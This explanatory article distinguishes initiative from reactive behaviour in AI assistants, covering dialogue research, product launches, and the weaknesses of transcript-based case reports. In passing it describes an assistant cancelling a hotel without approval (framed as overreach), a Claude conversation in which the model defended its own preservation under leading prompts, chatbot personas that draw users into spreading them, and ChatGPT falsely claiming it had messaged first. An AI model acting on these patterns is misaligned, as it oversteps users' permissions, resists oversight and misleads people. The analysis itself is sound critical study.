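# Initiative and reaction in conversational AI assistants, and how a baseline is used to test for a change

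## What counts as initiative in an AI assistant

A conversational AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a program that uses a large language model to answer messages written in ordinary language. A large language model is a statistical model that has learned from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. For most of their short history, these assistants have waited for a person to ask something and then answered, which researchers call reactive behaviour. When an assistant does or says something that nobody asked for, researchers call this initiative or, more often in recent papers, proactivity.

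Proactivity has no settled meaning. In *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, a research workshop proposal, Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) complain that designers use the same label for a simple reminder and for a system that works out what its user is trying to achieve and acts on it. They look to organisational psychology, where proactive behaviour means self-initiated, future-oriented action that aims to improve a situation or prevent a problem. That definition suits employees, because a researcher can ask them what they were trying to do. It is hard to apply to an assistant, because a log shows what the assistant did but people still argue about whether any aim lay behind it.

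Defining the terms by what can be seen in a log is safer. A *reactive response* is output that does what a user asked for in a message, including the steps needed to do it. A *standing instruction* is text about how to behave that the model receives every time it runs. *Initiative* is an act or contribution that neither a request nor a standing instruction called for.

The distinction matters most when somebody claims that an assistant has changed. If a developer adds long-term memory to an assistant, and a week later it asks a user, unprompted, how her job interview went, the memory may be the cause. But the assistant may always have asked such questions without her noticing, or the company may have changed the underlying model in the same week. To separate these possibilities, a researcher needs a *baseline*, which is a record of behaviour under fixed, documented conditions from before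 the change, and a *control*, which is a comparison run or account that is alike in every respect except the change under study. The researcher also needs to count *opportunities*, the moments at which the assistant could have taken initiative, whether or not it did. The *initiative rate* is the number of opportunities at which it took initiative divided by all the opportunities observed. Three volunteered remarks in a day is a rate of 75% if the assistant had four opportunities, but less than 1% if it had four hundred.

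All of this assumes that people can agree on whether anyone asked for a given act, which is harder than it sounds.

### How a model comes to produce anything

A language model is a large file of numbers that does nothing until a surrounding program passes text to it. In current assistants, the program usually assembles that text from four parts: a standing instruction written by the developer, which the user can sometimes add to; the conversation so far; notes the program has saved from earlier conversations, known as memory; and a list of tools, such as one for reading a calendar and one for sending email, with a description of how to request each.

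The model then continues the text with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a closing message or the program reaches a limit. A single run can therefore contain dozens of acts. For example, a user may type one line and get one line back after the assistant has searched her whole mailbox.

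The *trigger* is whatever starts the run, usually a user's message. It can also be a timer. The program may run the model at seven every morning, or at short regular intervals, which developers call a heartbeat. An event in another program can also be a trigger. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe automations, new on 29 September 2026, that start when something changes in a connected app. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT prepares a summary when new information arrives in a channel the user has asked it to monitor.

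A small study from Copenhagen illustrates the difference between a trigger and mere input. For *(Computer) Vision in Action*, Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026) filmed a blind woman, whom they call Laura, as she searched a blanket for a stain. She tried first with a voice agent that could see through her phone's camera, and moments later with an experienced sighted volunteer who could see through the same kind of camera. The volunteer kept starting new actions because of what came into view. The agent also had the video but started nothing because of it. A likely explanation is that the agent's program treated Laura's speech as a trigger and the camera image only as material for the next reply. The comparison rests on two fragments with one participant, and Rudaz and colleagues treat its lessons as local.

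Every message an assistant produces has a trigger and an input, so none is spontaneous in the strong sense. If initiative meant output without a cause, no assistant would ever show it, and people probably wouldn't either. Initiative has to be a relation between an act and what somebody asked for, so a researcher looks for it by comparing the act with the request rather than by searching the log for an act without a cause.

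### Three questions about each act

Talk about proactive assistants tends to run together three questions that have separate answers:

1. What triggered the run?
2. Did the act go beyond what the user had requested?
3. Had a standing instruction already called for the act?

The usual definitions make it easy to confuse two very different events. Rudaz and colleagues, summarizing the research on conversational agents, use "proactivity" for both starting an interaction and making any unprompted contribution during one. Starting an interaction requires only a trigger, so even a kitchen timer can do it. Whether a contribution during a conversation is unprompted depends on what the user requested, and an assistant can make one even if it has never sent the first message.

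Whether a user's message triggered an action is not enough to determine whether the action counts as initiative. A news summary that arrives at eight each morning because the user scheduled it is not initiative, even though no message triggered that run, because she asked for the content. If a user asks an assistant to correct the spelling in a letter and it rearranges the letter's argument, the rearrangement is initiative, even though her message triggered the run.

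On 7 October 2026, OpenAI introduced a feature that lets GPT-6, the model in ChatGPT's ordinary chat, begin an answer while it is still thinking or using tools, and then add further findings. These additions are reactive even though no new message prompts them, because they are part of the run that the user's question started and they answer that question.

An act is a reactive response if the user requested it or if it was a step needed to do what she requested. Any other act is an *instructed act* if a standing instruction called for it, and initiative if not. The trigger does not change the label, but the record should include it because it determines when the assistant had opportunities to act. An assistant that only a user's message can start has no opportunities while its user is asleep, so its silence overnight is not evidence of anything.

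A user's request can remain in effect after the conversation ends. If a user says "Remind me on Friday to call the bank," the reminder on Friday is a reactive response to that request, even if a timer triggers the run and the user has forgotten asking.

It is hard to decide how specific a standing instruction must be before it calls for an act. "Send the weather at seven" calls for a weather message, but "Be proactive" or "look for ways to help before the user asks" calls for nothing in particular. If a researcher counts every helpful act as instructed whenever such a vague line is present, an assistant with that line can never take initiative, however surprising its behaviour. If she ignores the line, an assistant whose developer told it to be forward will seem to be forward on its own. A workable rule is that an instruction calls for an act if someone who read it beforehand could have named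 the kind of act and the occasion for it. An act under a vaguer instruction counts as initiative, and the researcher notes the instruction next to it. Other rules are defensible, but using different rules for the baseline and the period after the change would ruin the comparison.

Training raises a similar worry. Many assistants end an answer by offering more help because of how their developers trained them, without any instruction in the text of the run. Such an offer is minor and predictable, but it counts as initiative under the definition because nobody asked for it, whether or not it is original.

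Users also often cannot see the standing instructions behind a message. A user who gets a friendly note about her sister's birthday may take it for initiative, even though the developer instructed the assistant to "mention family birthdays that appear in the calendar". The developer has better evidence of why the note was sent, because a screenshot posted by the user will not show that instruction.

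### What the study of dialogue settled, and for whom

Linguists and computer scientists studied who leads a conversation long before language models could hold one. They used the term *mixed initiative* for conversations in which the lead passes back and forth. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Mixed Initiative in Information-Seeking Dialogues for Conversational Search* (2021) traces the field back to rules in Whittaker and Stenton's *Cues and control in Expert-Client Dialogues* (1988) and treats Walker and Whittaker's *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue* (1990) as the first systematic study. In this tradition, initiative means control over the direction of the conversation.

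Whittaker and Stenton classified each utterance as an assertion, a command, a question, or a prompt, which is an expression such as "okay" or "uh-huh" with no content of its own. A command gives control to its speaker. An assertion does too, unless it answers a question, and so does a question, unless it responds to a question or command from the other party. A prompt gives control to the hearer. When a turn contained several utterances, Whittaker and Stenton applied these rules only to the last.

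Walker and Whittaker applied these rules to 1,862 turns of recorded conversation from a personal finance radio show, calls to a software helpline, and sessions in which an instructor told an apprentice, by telephone or keyboard, how to assemble a plastic water pump. The instructor controlled 91% of the turns in the pump sessions. In the advice conversations, the expert controlled only 60% on the radio and 51% on the helpline, because the caller knew things about the problem that the expert did not.

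Walker and Whittaker's most useful finding for the study of assistants concerns interruptions, meaning any point where the party without control takes it. Apprentices hardly ever led, but they made 73% of the interruptions in the pump sessions, typically to report that a part would not fit. Callers in the advice conversations made only 29%. Walker and Whittaker explain the pattern with a principle of joint planning, under which a listener who knows of an obstacle to the plan should interrupt, so a listener who stays silent signals that there is none. On this account, the junior party often takes the initiative when they can see something the leader cannot. An assistant with access to its user's calendar is often in that position.

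The rules work less well on an assistant that carries out orders. Suppose a user writes "move my meeting" and the assistant replies "I have moved it to Thursday." The reply is an assertion that answers a command, not a question, so under the rules control now lies with the assistant, even though it has only obeyed. A deeper problem is that the rules classify only utterances, so they have no category for an action the assistant takes silently, such as cancelling a booking through a tool. They also do not cover a message that a timer sends after a day's silence, because they were designed for live conversation between two people.

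Seven years later, Chu-Carroll and Brown argued in *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* that a single thread of control was too coarse. In their example, a student tells an adviser that she wants to take a course in natural language processing to meet a requirement, and asks who teaches it. The adviser might simply name the teacher. If she instead says that the student can't take the course because she lacks a prerequisite, she takes *dialogue initiative*, which means she leads the talk. If she also recommends a different course, she takes *task initiative* as well, because she now directs how the two of them will reach the goal.

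Leading a task and leading the conversation about it are two kinds of initiative, and different parties can hold them at the same time. Chu-Carroll and Brown found this in about a quarter of 1,042 turns of dialogue about moving freight by rail. In nearly all of those turns, one party briefly led the conversation while the other still led the task. Even trained readers found it hard to tell the two apart, and three coders agreed less well on who led the task than on who led the conversation.

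Chu-Carroll and Brown's split between task and dialogue initiative has two problems for present purposes. They give task initiative to a speaker whose utterances propose actions, so their definition misses an assistant that acts without proposing anything, even though acting directs the task more forcefully than a proposal could. The split also doesn't distinguish leading from acting unasked. In their scheme, "Any suggestions?" is a cue that hands both kinds of initiative to the hearer. If an assistant then suggests a plan, it holds the task initiative, but it has also done what the user requested. The suggestion is therefore a reactive response, which a study using the older labels would count as initiative.

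How much initiative an utterance shows also depends on its context. Hardy, Paranjape and Manning (2021), in *Effective Social Chatbot Strategies for Increasing User Initiative*, studied user initiative in conversations with a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa devices. They note that "I love dogs" is a modest contribution after "What's your favorite animal?" and a bigger one after "What would you like to talk about?", although the utterance type is the same. They replaced the yes-or-no judgement with five levels, from none to abrupt, based on how far the speaker changes the conversation's path. Requests to assistants also differ by degree, in how much they leave the assistant to decide. "Sort out my Thursday" leaves much more open than "Move the two o'clock", so an assistant that rearranges three appointments in response to it has arguably stayed within the request.

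Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) has a different subject, the design of software that shares control with its user. Kaur, Lyu and Shah's *Position* (2026) cites it for the approach whose main problem is how to allocate initiative, that is, who should act, when, and how strongly. Even a good guess at what the user wants may not justify acting on it. Depending on how uncertain the guess is and how much acting would disturb the user, the system may make a suggestion, ask for clarification or hold back.

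An example shows how such a policy behaves. Suppose an assistant suspects that its user no longer needs a hotel room, and let *p* be the probability that this is right. A correct cancellation saves her 100 euros. A mistaken one costs her 300, because she must book again at a late price. Asking her first causes annoyance equivalent to losing 2 euros. Cancelling unasked is then worth 100*p* − 300(1 − *p*), asking first is worth 100*p* − 2, and doing nothing is worth zero. Asking is better than doing nothing once *p* exceeds 2%. Cancelling unasked is better than asking only when 300(1 − *p*) is below 2, which means the assistant must be more than 99.3% sure. The numbers are invented, but whenever a mistake does far more harm than a question, asking is the best choice over a wide range of probabilities.

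This is good advice for designers, because an assistant can use the calculation to decide whether an unrequested act is worth the risk. A researcher coding a log has to decide whether the act was requested at all. If it wasn't, she labels it as initiative whether it turned out excellent or disastrous, and evaluates it afterwards.

### One request, six acts

An example shows how the labels apply. On Monday a user writes, "Please move Wednesday's budget meeting to Thursday at four." Her assistant can access her calendar, her email and a hotel booking site. Its standing instructions include sending her the weather forecast at seven each morning for the location in her calendar for that day.

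The assistant reads the user's calendar and moves the meeting. It reports the move and mentions that the meeting now overlaps with her train to Lyon, which leaves at 4:30 on Thursday. It offers to cancel the hotel she booked there for that night, then cancels it in the same run without waiting for a reply. At seven on Tuesday, it sends her a note about the weather.

| Act | What triggered the run? | Beyond the request? | Did a standing instruction call for it? | Label |
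|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the calendar | User's message | No, a needed step | No | Reactive response |
| Moves the meeting | User's message | No | No | Reactive response |
| Mentions the train | User's message | Yes | No | Initiative (a remark) |
| Offers to cancel the hotel | User's message | Yes | No | Initiative (an offer) |
| Cancels the hotel | User's message | Yes | No | Initiative (an act) |
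| Sends the weather note | Timer | Yes | Yes | Instructed act |

The user didn't explicitly ask the assistant to read her calendar, but it had to do so to move the meeting. Reading the calendar was therefore reactive, because the definition of a reactive response includes steps needed to carry out the request. The definition would not have covered opening her correspondence with the hotel, because the assistant didn't need it to move a budget meeting.

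The remark about the train is the least certain label in the table. The argument for calling it initiative is that the assistant had already completed the request as worded, and the remark added something further. If the change had failed because another meeting was already booked for Thursday at four, reporting the clash would have been reactive, since the user needs to know why her request failed. But "move the meeting" could also mean "move it to a time I can attend", which would make the warning part of the request. Any competent human secretary would have given that warning, and on the principle that Walker and Whittaker describe, the user would have taken silence to mean that Thursday at four was clear. The practical problem with this broader reading is that a researcher who treats every expected courtesy as part of the request will exclude most of the useful initiative that assistants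 show.

The offer to cancel the hotel takes more initiative than the remark. In Chu-Carroll and Brown's terms, the assistant led only the conversation when it mentioned the train, but it also led the task when it offered to cancel the hotel. Nothing outside the conversation has changed yet, and the user can ignore the offer without consequence.

The cancellation does change something outside the conversation. It was initiative even though it followed the assistant's offer, because an offer is not a request and the user had not answered. If she had written "yes, please", the same tool call would have been a reactive response. Access to the booking site means that the assistant was able to cancel, and perhaps that it was allowed to, but not that anyone had asked it to. A careful record should have a separate column for permission, because an assistant can take initiative well within its permissions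 or far outside them.

Kaur and colleagues borrow a model from management research that divides work into three zones: a core of prescribed duties, where deviation is unwelcome; a surrounding zone of discretion, where initiative is worthwhile because mistakes are recoverable; and overreach, which is anything beyond that. The remark and the offer fall within the zone of discretion. The cancellation is overreach, especially if the hotel has since sold the room. The table records the kind of each act because a count of three acts of initiative would not show this difference.

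Of the six acts, the weather note is the only one outside the request that is not initiative, although it looks like the clearest case because no message comes before it. A line in the standing instruction specifies the act, the occasion and the hour. Small changes to the story would change the answer, even with a timer still as the trigger. If the user had asked the week before for a forecast each morning, the note would be a reaction to that request. If a general heartbeat had woken the assistant, with no instruction about weather, and the assistant had then produced a forecast, the note would be initiative on Tuesday. If the assistant had set a timer for itself on Monday while moving the meeting, setting the timer would be the initiative. The note would only carry out that plan, so counting both would count one decision twice.

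### Assistants that message first

Until recently, most of this interested mainly researchers because the assistants people used could not start a conversation, but several could by the end of 2026.

An early example is Pulse, which OpenAI released as a preview to ChatGPT's Pro subscribers on mobile on 25 September 2025, as Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) reported. Pulse does research in the background, using the user's chats, feedback and any connected apps, and presents the results as a set of cards. Adam Fry, who led the product, told Platformer that it was meant to deliver a set of insights and updates each day. Because it runs daily, Pulse is more like the weather note than the remark about the train, though the model chooses the subjects. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* describes the feature as a first step from answering questions towards an assistant that works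 on the user's behalf.

Meta released a personal agent called Muse in the United States in September 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* cites an estimate of about 2.8 million downloads in Muse's first two weeks. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent keeps working after the user closes the app and comes back when something changes or when it needs her approval. A return when something changes is an event trigger, while a return for approval is a pause in a task she has already assigned. Meta also promises unprompted suggestions, such as a menu for a dinner party, based on details the user mentioned only once, but it does not specify what starts the run that produces them.

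OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which it describes as always-on agents inside ChatGPT. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* confirms that the launch covered Pro and Business Premium subscribers in eligible markets. On 28 October, OpenAI began testing dots that can text their users unprompted, at first only for Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* then announced the extension of dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and to Europe. InfoCity's *OpenAI открыла доступ к ИИ-агентам Dots для подписчиков ChatGPT Plus* (2026) covered that release in December.

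Google's position is less clear. Android Authority's *Here's your first look at Google's upcoming 'Proactive Assistance' feature for Gemini*, from April 2026, describes a feature that its reporters found in the Google app's code and switched on. It would offer suggestions based on what is on the screen, notifications and data from apps the user has approved, so the user's own activity on the phone would trigger it. At that point, Google had not released the feature or given a release date. The report is good evidence that Google planned the feature, but it doesn't show that anyone could use it by the end of the year.

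Applying the three questions to these products shows that their advertising uses "proactive" for behaviour under all the labels. OpenAI gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, reads the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once she approves. If she never asked for price tracking, the alert is an instructed act when the dot's standing instruction mentions prices and initiative when it does not, and she cannot tell which from the message. The refund request is a reactive response because the dot waits for her approval. Meta requires the same kind of approval before emails and purchases. Approval steps thus leave an assistant free to make remarks and offers but prevent unrequested acts such as the hotel cancellation.

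A dot with no assigned task is the hardest of these cases to classify. The Indian Express reports that it then does "proactive research" in the connected apps, with read-only access, so it cannot send messages or change anything. No user asks for a particular search, but the product's design guarantees that the dot will search for something, so the searching itself is an instructed act. The dot may still show initiative in choosing what to look into and whether to bring the result to its user, provided that no instruction settled those choices in advance.

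In *Profoundly Proactive*, a blog post on the new assistants, the investor Siegler (2026) praises a start-up called Instinct for messaging its users from the very beginning to tell them what the service can do. He regards such unprompted contact as the key to the whole category, and for users it may well be. But a welcome message is weak evidence about an assistant's behaviour, because the company probably planned it.

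## Case reports: what a few transcripts can show

Claims that an assistant has begun to act on its own usually start with a transcript. Someone has a surprising conversation and posts a screenshot or the text with an interpretation. Such a case report covers one conversation or a handful, and it normally has neither a baseline nor a control. The three discussed below each go wrong at a different point.

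### A message that seemed to come first

In September 2024, a year before OpenAI released Pulse, a Reddit user called SentuBill opened ChatGPT and found a conversation he had not started. It began: "How was your first week at high school? Did you settle in well?" When he asked whether ChatGPT had just messaged him first, it replied that it had, because it wanted to check in. *ChatGPT conversation allegedly started without user's input* includes a longer excerpt, in which he then asked if this was a new update. ChatGPT said it was, and that the update let it follow up on things they had talked about.

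The screenshot showed no sign that SentuBill had set anything up. Other users soon described similar messages, including one who had asked ChatGPT about health symptoms and got a question about them a week later. Laptop Mag's *ChatGPT is doing something strange, and it could change AI chatbots forever* (2024) first suggested that OpenAI might be testing a new feature on selected users.

Sceptics suspected that the exchange was fake, and the developer Benjamin de Kraker showed how easily someone could stage one. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Says It's Fixed Issue Where ChatGPT Appeared to Be Messaging Users* that de Kraker added custom instructions telling ChatGPT to prompt the user straight away, then deleted his own first message, which left a very similar log. Some publications had already declared the exchange authentic because they had seen its log on OpenAI's site. That log was evidence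 only against a doctored picture, since a staged conversation would leave much the same log.

OpenAI then told reporters that it had fixed a fault in which the model tried to respond to a user's message that had failed to send properly and appeared blank. OpenAI said the model gave either a generic response or one that drew on its memory of earlier conversations. By this account, a user's message had triggered the run, but the transcript was misleading because readers could not see that trigger. Beebom's *OpenAI Confirms ChatGPT Did Message Users First, But It Won’t Anymore* misreported OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT had *appeared* to start conversations as confirmation that it had started them.

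ChatGPT's own account was also wrong, probably because the model had only a misleading transcript to go on. When SentuBill asked whether ChatGPT had written first, the program passed the model the conversation so far, in which the model's question came before any legible words from him. "Yes" is a natural continuation of that text, and the model had no separate record of what had started the run. It had even less basis for the story about an update. TechRadar's *OpenAI says ChatGPT messaging first was a bug, not a new feature* took OpenAI's statement to mean that ChatGPT could not, for the time being, start a conversation.

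Fifteen months later, PiunikaWeb (2025) described a new wave of users who said that ChatGPT had opened a chat unprompted. One user said that it had offered to help with "worldbuilding" but later insisted that it could not have started the chat. In the similar-looking 2024 case, ChatGPT had confidently admitted to starting the chat. Neither answer helps to establish what triggered the run.

Only OpenAI could see the trigger, so accepting its explanation of the 2024 case means trusting the company. The explanation fits the details well. A blank message would account for both the generic openers and the ones that drew on memory, and it would explain why several users saw them at about the same time. SentuBill's screenshot could still have come from a trick like de Kraker's rather than from the fault.

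The question about school is still hard to label. The blank message contained no request, so the model raised the subject without being asked, unless it had a standing instruction to use its memory that way. A coder could reasonably call this a small act of initiative in a run that the user had triggered. But the screenshot became famous for the false claim that ChatGPT had started the conversation.

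### Claude in an endless loop

*What Claude Does When the Conversation Never Ends*, a post submitted to the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, draws a more ambitious conclusion. Its author wrote a program that runs Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in a loop without waiting for a user.

Claude could search the web, run code, and choose to sleep, which stopped the loop. It was told that the conversation would never end. A simulated day lasted 24 minutes, and at set hours Claude received messages about the time, such as one saying that it was six in the morning and Claude was awake and full of energy. Claude wrote its findings and feelings in a journal, while a smaller model, Haiku, condensed everything so far into a memory of 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Messages from people joined the same queue as the time messages, as remarks from an "observer". Claude was run with four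 personas: a neutral one close to its usual system prompt, an optimist, a pessimist, and an emotional character modelled on Dostoyevsky.

All four started browsing and taking notes, and none chose to sleep. All four also reached questions about consciousness and existence in under five turns, or two simulated hours (two minutes of real time). The neutral persona picked an article about mapping a fly's brain because it discussed simulating consciousness. The pessimist focused on an article in *Nature* about whether AI can be conscious, and the optimist on the suicide of a teenager who had used ChatGPT. The Dostoyevsky persona read Anne Frank, wrote a poem, and was exclaiming "I MADE something" when the program reached its turn limit. The author concluded that the set-up had changed Claude's behaviour from reactive to "willed", meaning that it planned, created and left marks it knew would last.

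The main difficulty is that the author supplied most of what separates this behaviour from an ordinary chat. The loop runs the model again as soon as the last turn ends, and the model has to return something each time. This would produce constant activity whether or not the model had any motivation of its own. The journal entries were also instructed, since the author lists a "self-documentation mandate" among the three things the application changed.

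The choice of what to read is more plausibly initiative. The author deliberately kept the personas vague, using phrases such as "you are generally inquisitive being" instead of "you are interested in world news". Nobody could have predicted an article about a fly's brain from that line, so the choice counts as modest initiative, though any report of it should also mention the persona. Calling the choice *willed* would add a claim about its cause, which the runs did not test.

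The author's best evidence is that four different personas converged on one subject, which suggests that something they shared was responsible. But they shared the model, the journal, the tools and the message that the conversation would never end, and the author varied none of these. The model alone may account for much of the convergence. Nautilus quotes a description of conversations between copies of Claude, most of which had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness by 30 turns. The themes are not identical, but they are similar enough that a general tendency of the model is a serious alternative to freedom from tasks as the explanation. Kyle Fish, who studies the possible welfare of AI models at Anthropic, said in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that he and his colleagues remained very uncertain about what caused the drift. They had hoped that somebody else would work it out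 after they published. Stefan Szeider tested several models more systematically in a comparable loop without tasks.

The author anticipates the reply that Claude is only reflecting what people write about AI, but finds it unsatisfying. Training data contains far more computer code than philosophy of mind, the author argues, so this reply doesn't explain why Claude didn't discuss the programming language Python. But a model continues the particular text in front of it, so how common a subject is in the training data overall matters much less than how often it follows similar text. A text in which an AI has unlimited time, no task and a journal for its feelings resembles science fiction about machine minds much more than it resembles a programming manual.

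### Continuity "without input from me"

The third report makes a smaller claim, and its author is more careful about it. A Swedish user of Claude who introduces herself as Sarah wrote about a project on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. She had begun the project two months earlier to see what would happen if she gave Claude as much independence as possible. She first noticed that Claude put continuity, meaning carrying more of itself from one session to the next, before everything else, including art and writing. She took this priority, which emerged "without input from me", as a sign that continuity mattered to Claude beyond its usefulness.

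Sarah and Claude then built scripts that stored what Claude called important and restored it at the start of each conversation. Claude also made pictures and got a blog, for which it wrote the prompt and set up a scheduled job. Meanwhile, Sarah worked on what she calls hedging, Claude's habit of adding qualifiers such as "something like concern". She came to suspect that training had produced these qualifiers. When they worked on dropping them, she found Claude's answers more consistent, specific and honest.

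Her post does not quote the conversation in which continuity first came up, and whether Claude showed initiative depends mostly on that conversation. Claude showed initiative if it raised the subject while she was asking about a spreadsheet, but it was reacting if she had asked what it would like to do with more independence, even if its answer was unexpected. "Without input from me" probably means that she did not suggest continuity herself. But proposing a project about an assistant's independence already strongly hints at which answers would fit, and losing its memory between sessions is an obvious limitation for an assistant to mention.

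The scripts make evidence from after the first session hard to use. Suppose Claude remarks once, by chance, that it values continuity, and the script saves the remark. The next conversation starts with that remark, so Claude is likely to repeat it, and the script saves the repetition too. After two months, the theme would look like a settled preference even though it began by chance. The coaching on qualifiers has the same flaw, because it would make the answers more uniform whether the qualifiers had been false modesty or an accurate statement of uncertainty.

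Several of the other acts were responses to requests. Claude made its first pictures after receiving the prompt "try art". A scheduled job publishes the blog posts, so the decision worth classifying is the one to set up that job, which Sarah and Claude appear to have made together.

Sarah ends by asking whether anyone has found a way to verify that what emerges in such long interactions is "genuine rather than shaped by the human involved", and says she has no good answer. It is the right question, but *genuine* is hard to test. A researcher could instead test whether Claude still raises continuity first when it has no saved memory and a different person opens the conversation without mentioning independence.

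### What goes wrong in an uncontrolled transcript

A fourth post, *Situational Awareness as a Prompt for LLM Parasitism*, annotates every step of a long conversation in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to describe itself as conscious and defend its own preservation. Together with the three reports, the notes show seven weaknesses.

People publish the striking transcripts. The author decided to write about this conversation partway through, after seeing the strongest behaviour of its kind in all of their testing, so readers don't see the weaker cases that came before it. This selection effect is much greater across all users. To use invented figures, if a fault affected one conversation in a million and people held a hundred million conversations a day, it would produce a hundred strange transcripts daily. A viral screenshot is therefore almost no evidence of how often an assistant behaves in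 a given way.

Leading questions are another problem. The annotations describe attempts to create loyalty, to drive a wedge between Claude and Anthropic, to offer Claude something close to role-play as a way to confess, and to pose as its ally. The author says they consistently encouraged the behaviour once it appeared. Most people ask leading questions without meaning to. SentuBill, for example, asked "Did you just message me first?", which suggested the answer that came back.

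Memory and custom instructions can shape a conversation without appearing in it, which is why De Kraker's trick with custom instructions worked. An honest user can also mislead readers this way, for instance by forgetting a preference she saved months ago. Sarah disclosed her scripts, but only a copy of the full text the model received would show what else was present.

Chance affects a transcript even when nothing is hidden. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. An unusual early draw can change the rest of the conversation. The prompts in the annotated conversation produced different claims when its author used them several times. Replies to prompts with very little content may be especially variable. *What Claude Saw Below* describes how Reddit users sent Claude Opus 5 only the words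 "see the below" followed by a dash. Some of the replies answered questions that nobody had asked, and in others the model reflected on its own identity. A retry button makes it easy to keep generating replies until a remarkable one appears and then post only that one.

None of the three reports records how many opportunities the assistant had to take the initiative, so we can't calculate an initiative rate from them. Claude must have had many occasions to mention continuity in two months of conversations, but Sarah's post records only those when it did. For the 2024 fault, we don't know how many blank messages led to a personal question and how many to a generic reply.

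The reports also apply their labels after the fact. The loop post treats the absence of sleep as a sign of motivation, but if one of the personas had gone to sleep, a sympathetic reader could have called that a decision too. A description that would fit every outcome gives no information about the behaviour. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing coding rules before they read the transcripts. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a related criticism of research into AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers did not intend. It compares that research with earlier attempts to show that apes can learn language, and recommends that researchers rely less on anecdotes, include control conditions, and avoid mentalistic words that the evidence does not warrant. The paper does not deny that scheming may be real, and the criticisms here likewise do not rule out initiative.

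All of these reports also rely on what the model said about itself. ChatGPT gave opposite answers in 2024 and 2025, which shows that such self-reports are weak evidence about a trigger. They are no better as evidence about motives when the user has spent an hour showing which answers are welcome. The person who annotated the conversation with Claude says repeatedly that its replies might be what it thought they wanted to hear. When they asked whether their prompts had produced its beliefs, Claude pointed to the incentives they had created, but that answer is also a self-report and deserves the same caution.

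### LessWrong's policy, and the best reply to it

LessWrong's moderators rejected the post about the endless loop under a rule headed "No Basic LLM Case Studies". They gave three reasons: the content of such posts is almost always very similar, the writer is usually wrong about how novel or interesting the case is, and most of the situations look like instances of "parasitic AI", meaning chatbot personas that draw their users into preserving and spreading them. In a broader notice attached to Deckard's *Why Scaling Creates "Out-of-Nowhere" Jumps* (2025), the moderators say that new users have flooded the site with text that language models wrote or helped to write. They exclude, among other things, dialogues with models offered as demonstrations of those models' properties.

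*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, addressed to people with such transcripts, shows how similar the cases are. The assistant chooses a name for itself, often "Nova". Together with the user, it discovers a new framework for AI alignment, frequently one about recursion or evolution. It then becomes interested in sharing the experience and may even recommend posting about it on LessWrong. If it does, it has influenced which transcripts reach the public, which is a further source of selection.

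This policy is reasonable for a forum with limited attention, but the reasons for it are weaker as an argument about evidence. An unoriginal report can still be true. A hundred similar reports from people who had never heard of one another would be some evidence that the behaviour is common, at least among users who talk to assistants in that way. The suspicion of parasitic AI is a rival explanation, and somebody would have to test it like any other. The policy does justify declining to treat one more similar transcript as a discovery.

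The best defence of case reports is that one counterexample can refute a claim that something never happens, or that it happens only under a certain condition, without sampling or a control group. The annotated conversation was meant to illustrate this. Some readers had attributed the strange claims of chatbots to "Spiralism", a quasi-religious vocabulary of spirals that users copy from one prompt to another. The author argued, correctly, that a single conversation with similar behaviour and no Spiralism would be enough to show that Spiralism was not necessary. But the annotated conversation cannot show that Claude behaves this way without encouragement, because the author encouraged it throughout.

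One transcript can prove that a behaviour is possible if it is authenticated, which requires the full text that the model received and a record of what triggered the run. A real page on the company's site is not enough. With both, the exchange about high school proves that a model given a blank message can take up a personal subject from memory, which is useful for a developer to know. Transcripts can also suggest hypotheses. Sarah's observation suggests one about which subjects Claude raises when it has few constraints, and the loop post suggests that a journal or a promise of endless time makes a model more likely to talk about itself. Both hypotheses are worth testing. These reports are misleading only when someone treats them as rates or as evidence of a change.

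### How little three conversations can rule out

A more careful user might hold three separate conversations before turning on an assistant's memory, and note that the assistant took no initiative in any of them. Assume that each conversation gives it one opportunity to take initiative, the conversations are independent, and the true initiative rate is *p*. The probability that it takes no initiative is 1 − *p* in one conversation and (1 − *p*)³ in all three.

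The highest rate still compatible with her result is the value of *p* at which three silent conversations in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)³ = 0.05 gives 1 − *p* = 0.37, so *p* is 0.63. Statisticians call this a one-sided 95% upper bound. Her three conversations are enough to rule out rates above 63%, but not lower ones. An assistant that takes initiative at half of its opportunities could have given her the same record.

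If an assistant shows no initiative in *n* conversations, the 95% upper bound on its rate of initiative is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The bound is 26% after ten conversations and 5% after sixty. For larger *n*, it is approximately 3/*n*, so excluding rates above 1% takes about three hundred conversations without initiative. The formula assumes that the conversations are independent, so it doesn't apply to sixty messages in a single chat, where each reply depends on the ones before it, or to sixty chats that share a memory.

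Now suppose she turns memory on, holds three more conversations, and sees initiative in two of them. Going from 0 of 3 to 2 of 3 looks like a large effect. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided. If memory made no difference, the two conversations with initiative were equally likely to be any of the 15 possible pairs among the six. In 3 of those pairs, both conversations come after the change, and no split could be more lopsided in that direction. The one-sided *p*-value is therefore 3/15, or 0.20.

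If memory had no effect, a result like hers would still arise by chance one time in five, far above the 5% limit that researchers conventionally use. This does not mean there is a 20% chance that memory had no effect. Even if all three conversations after the change had contained initiative, the *p*-value would have been 1 in 20, exactly at the conventional limit, so any firmer conclusion requires larger before-and-after comparisons.

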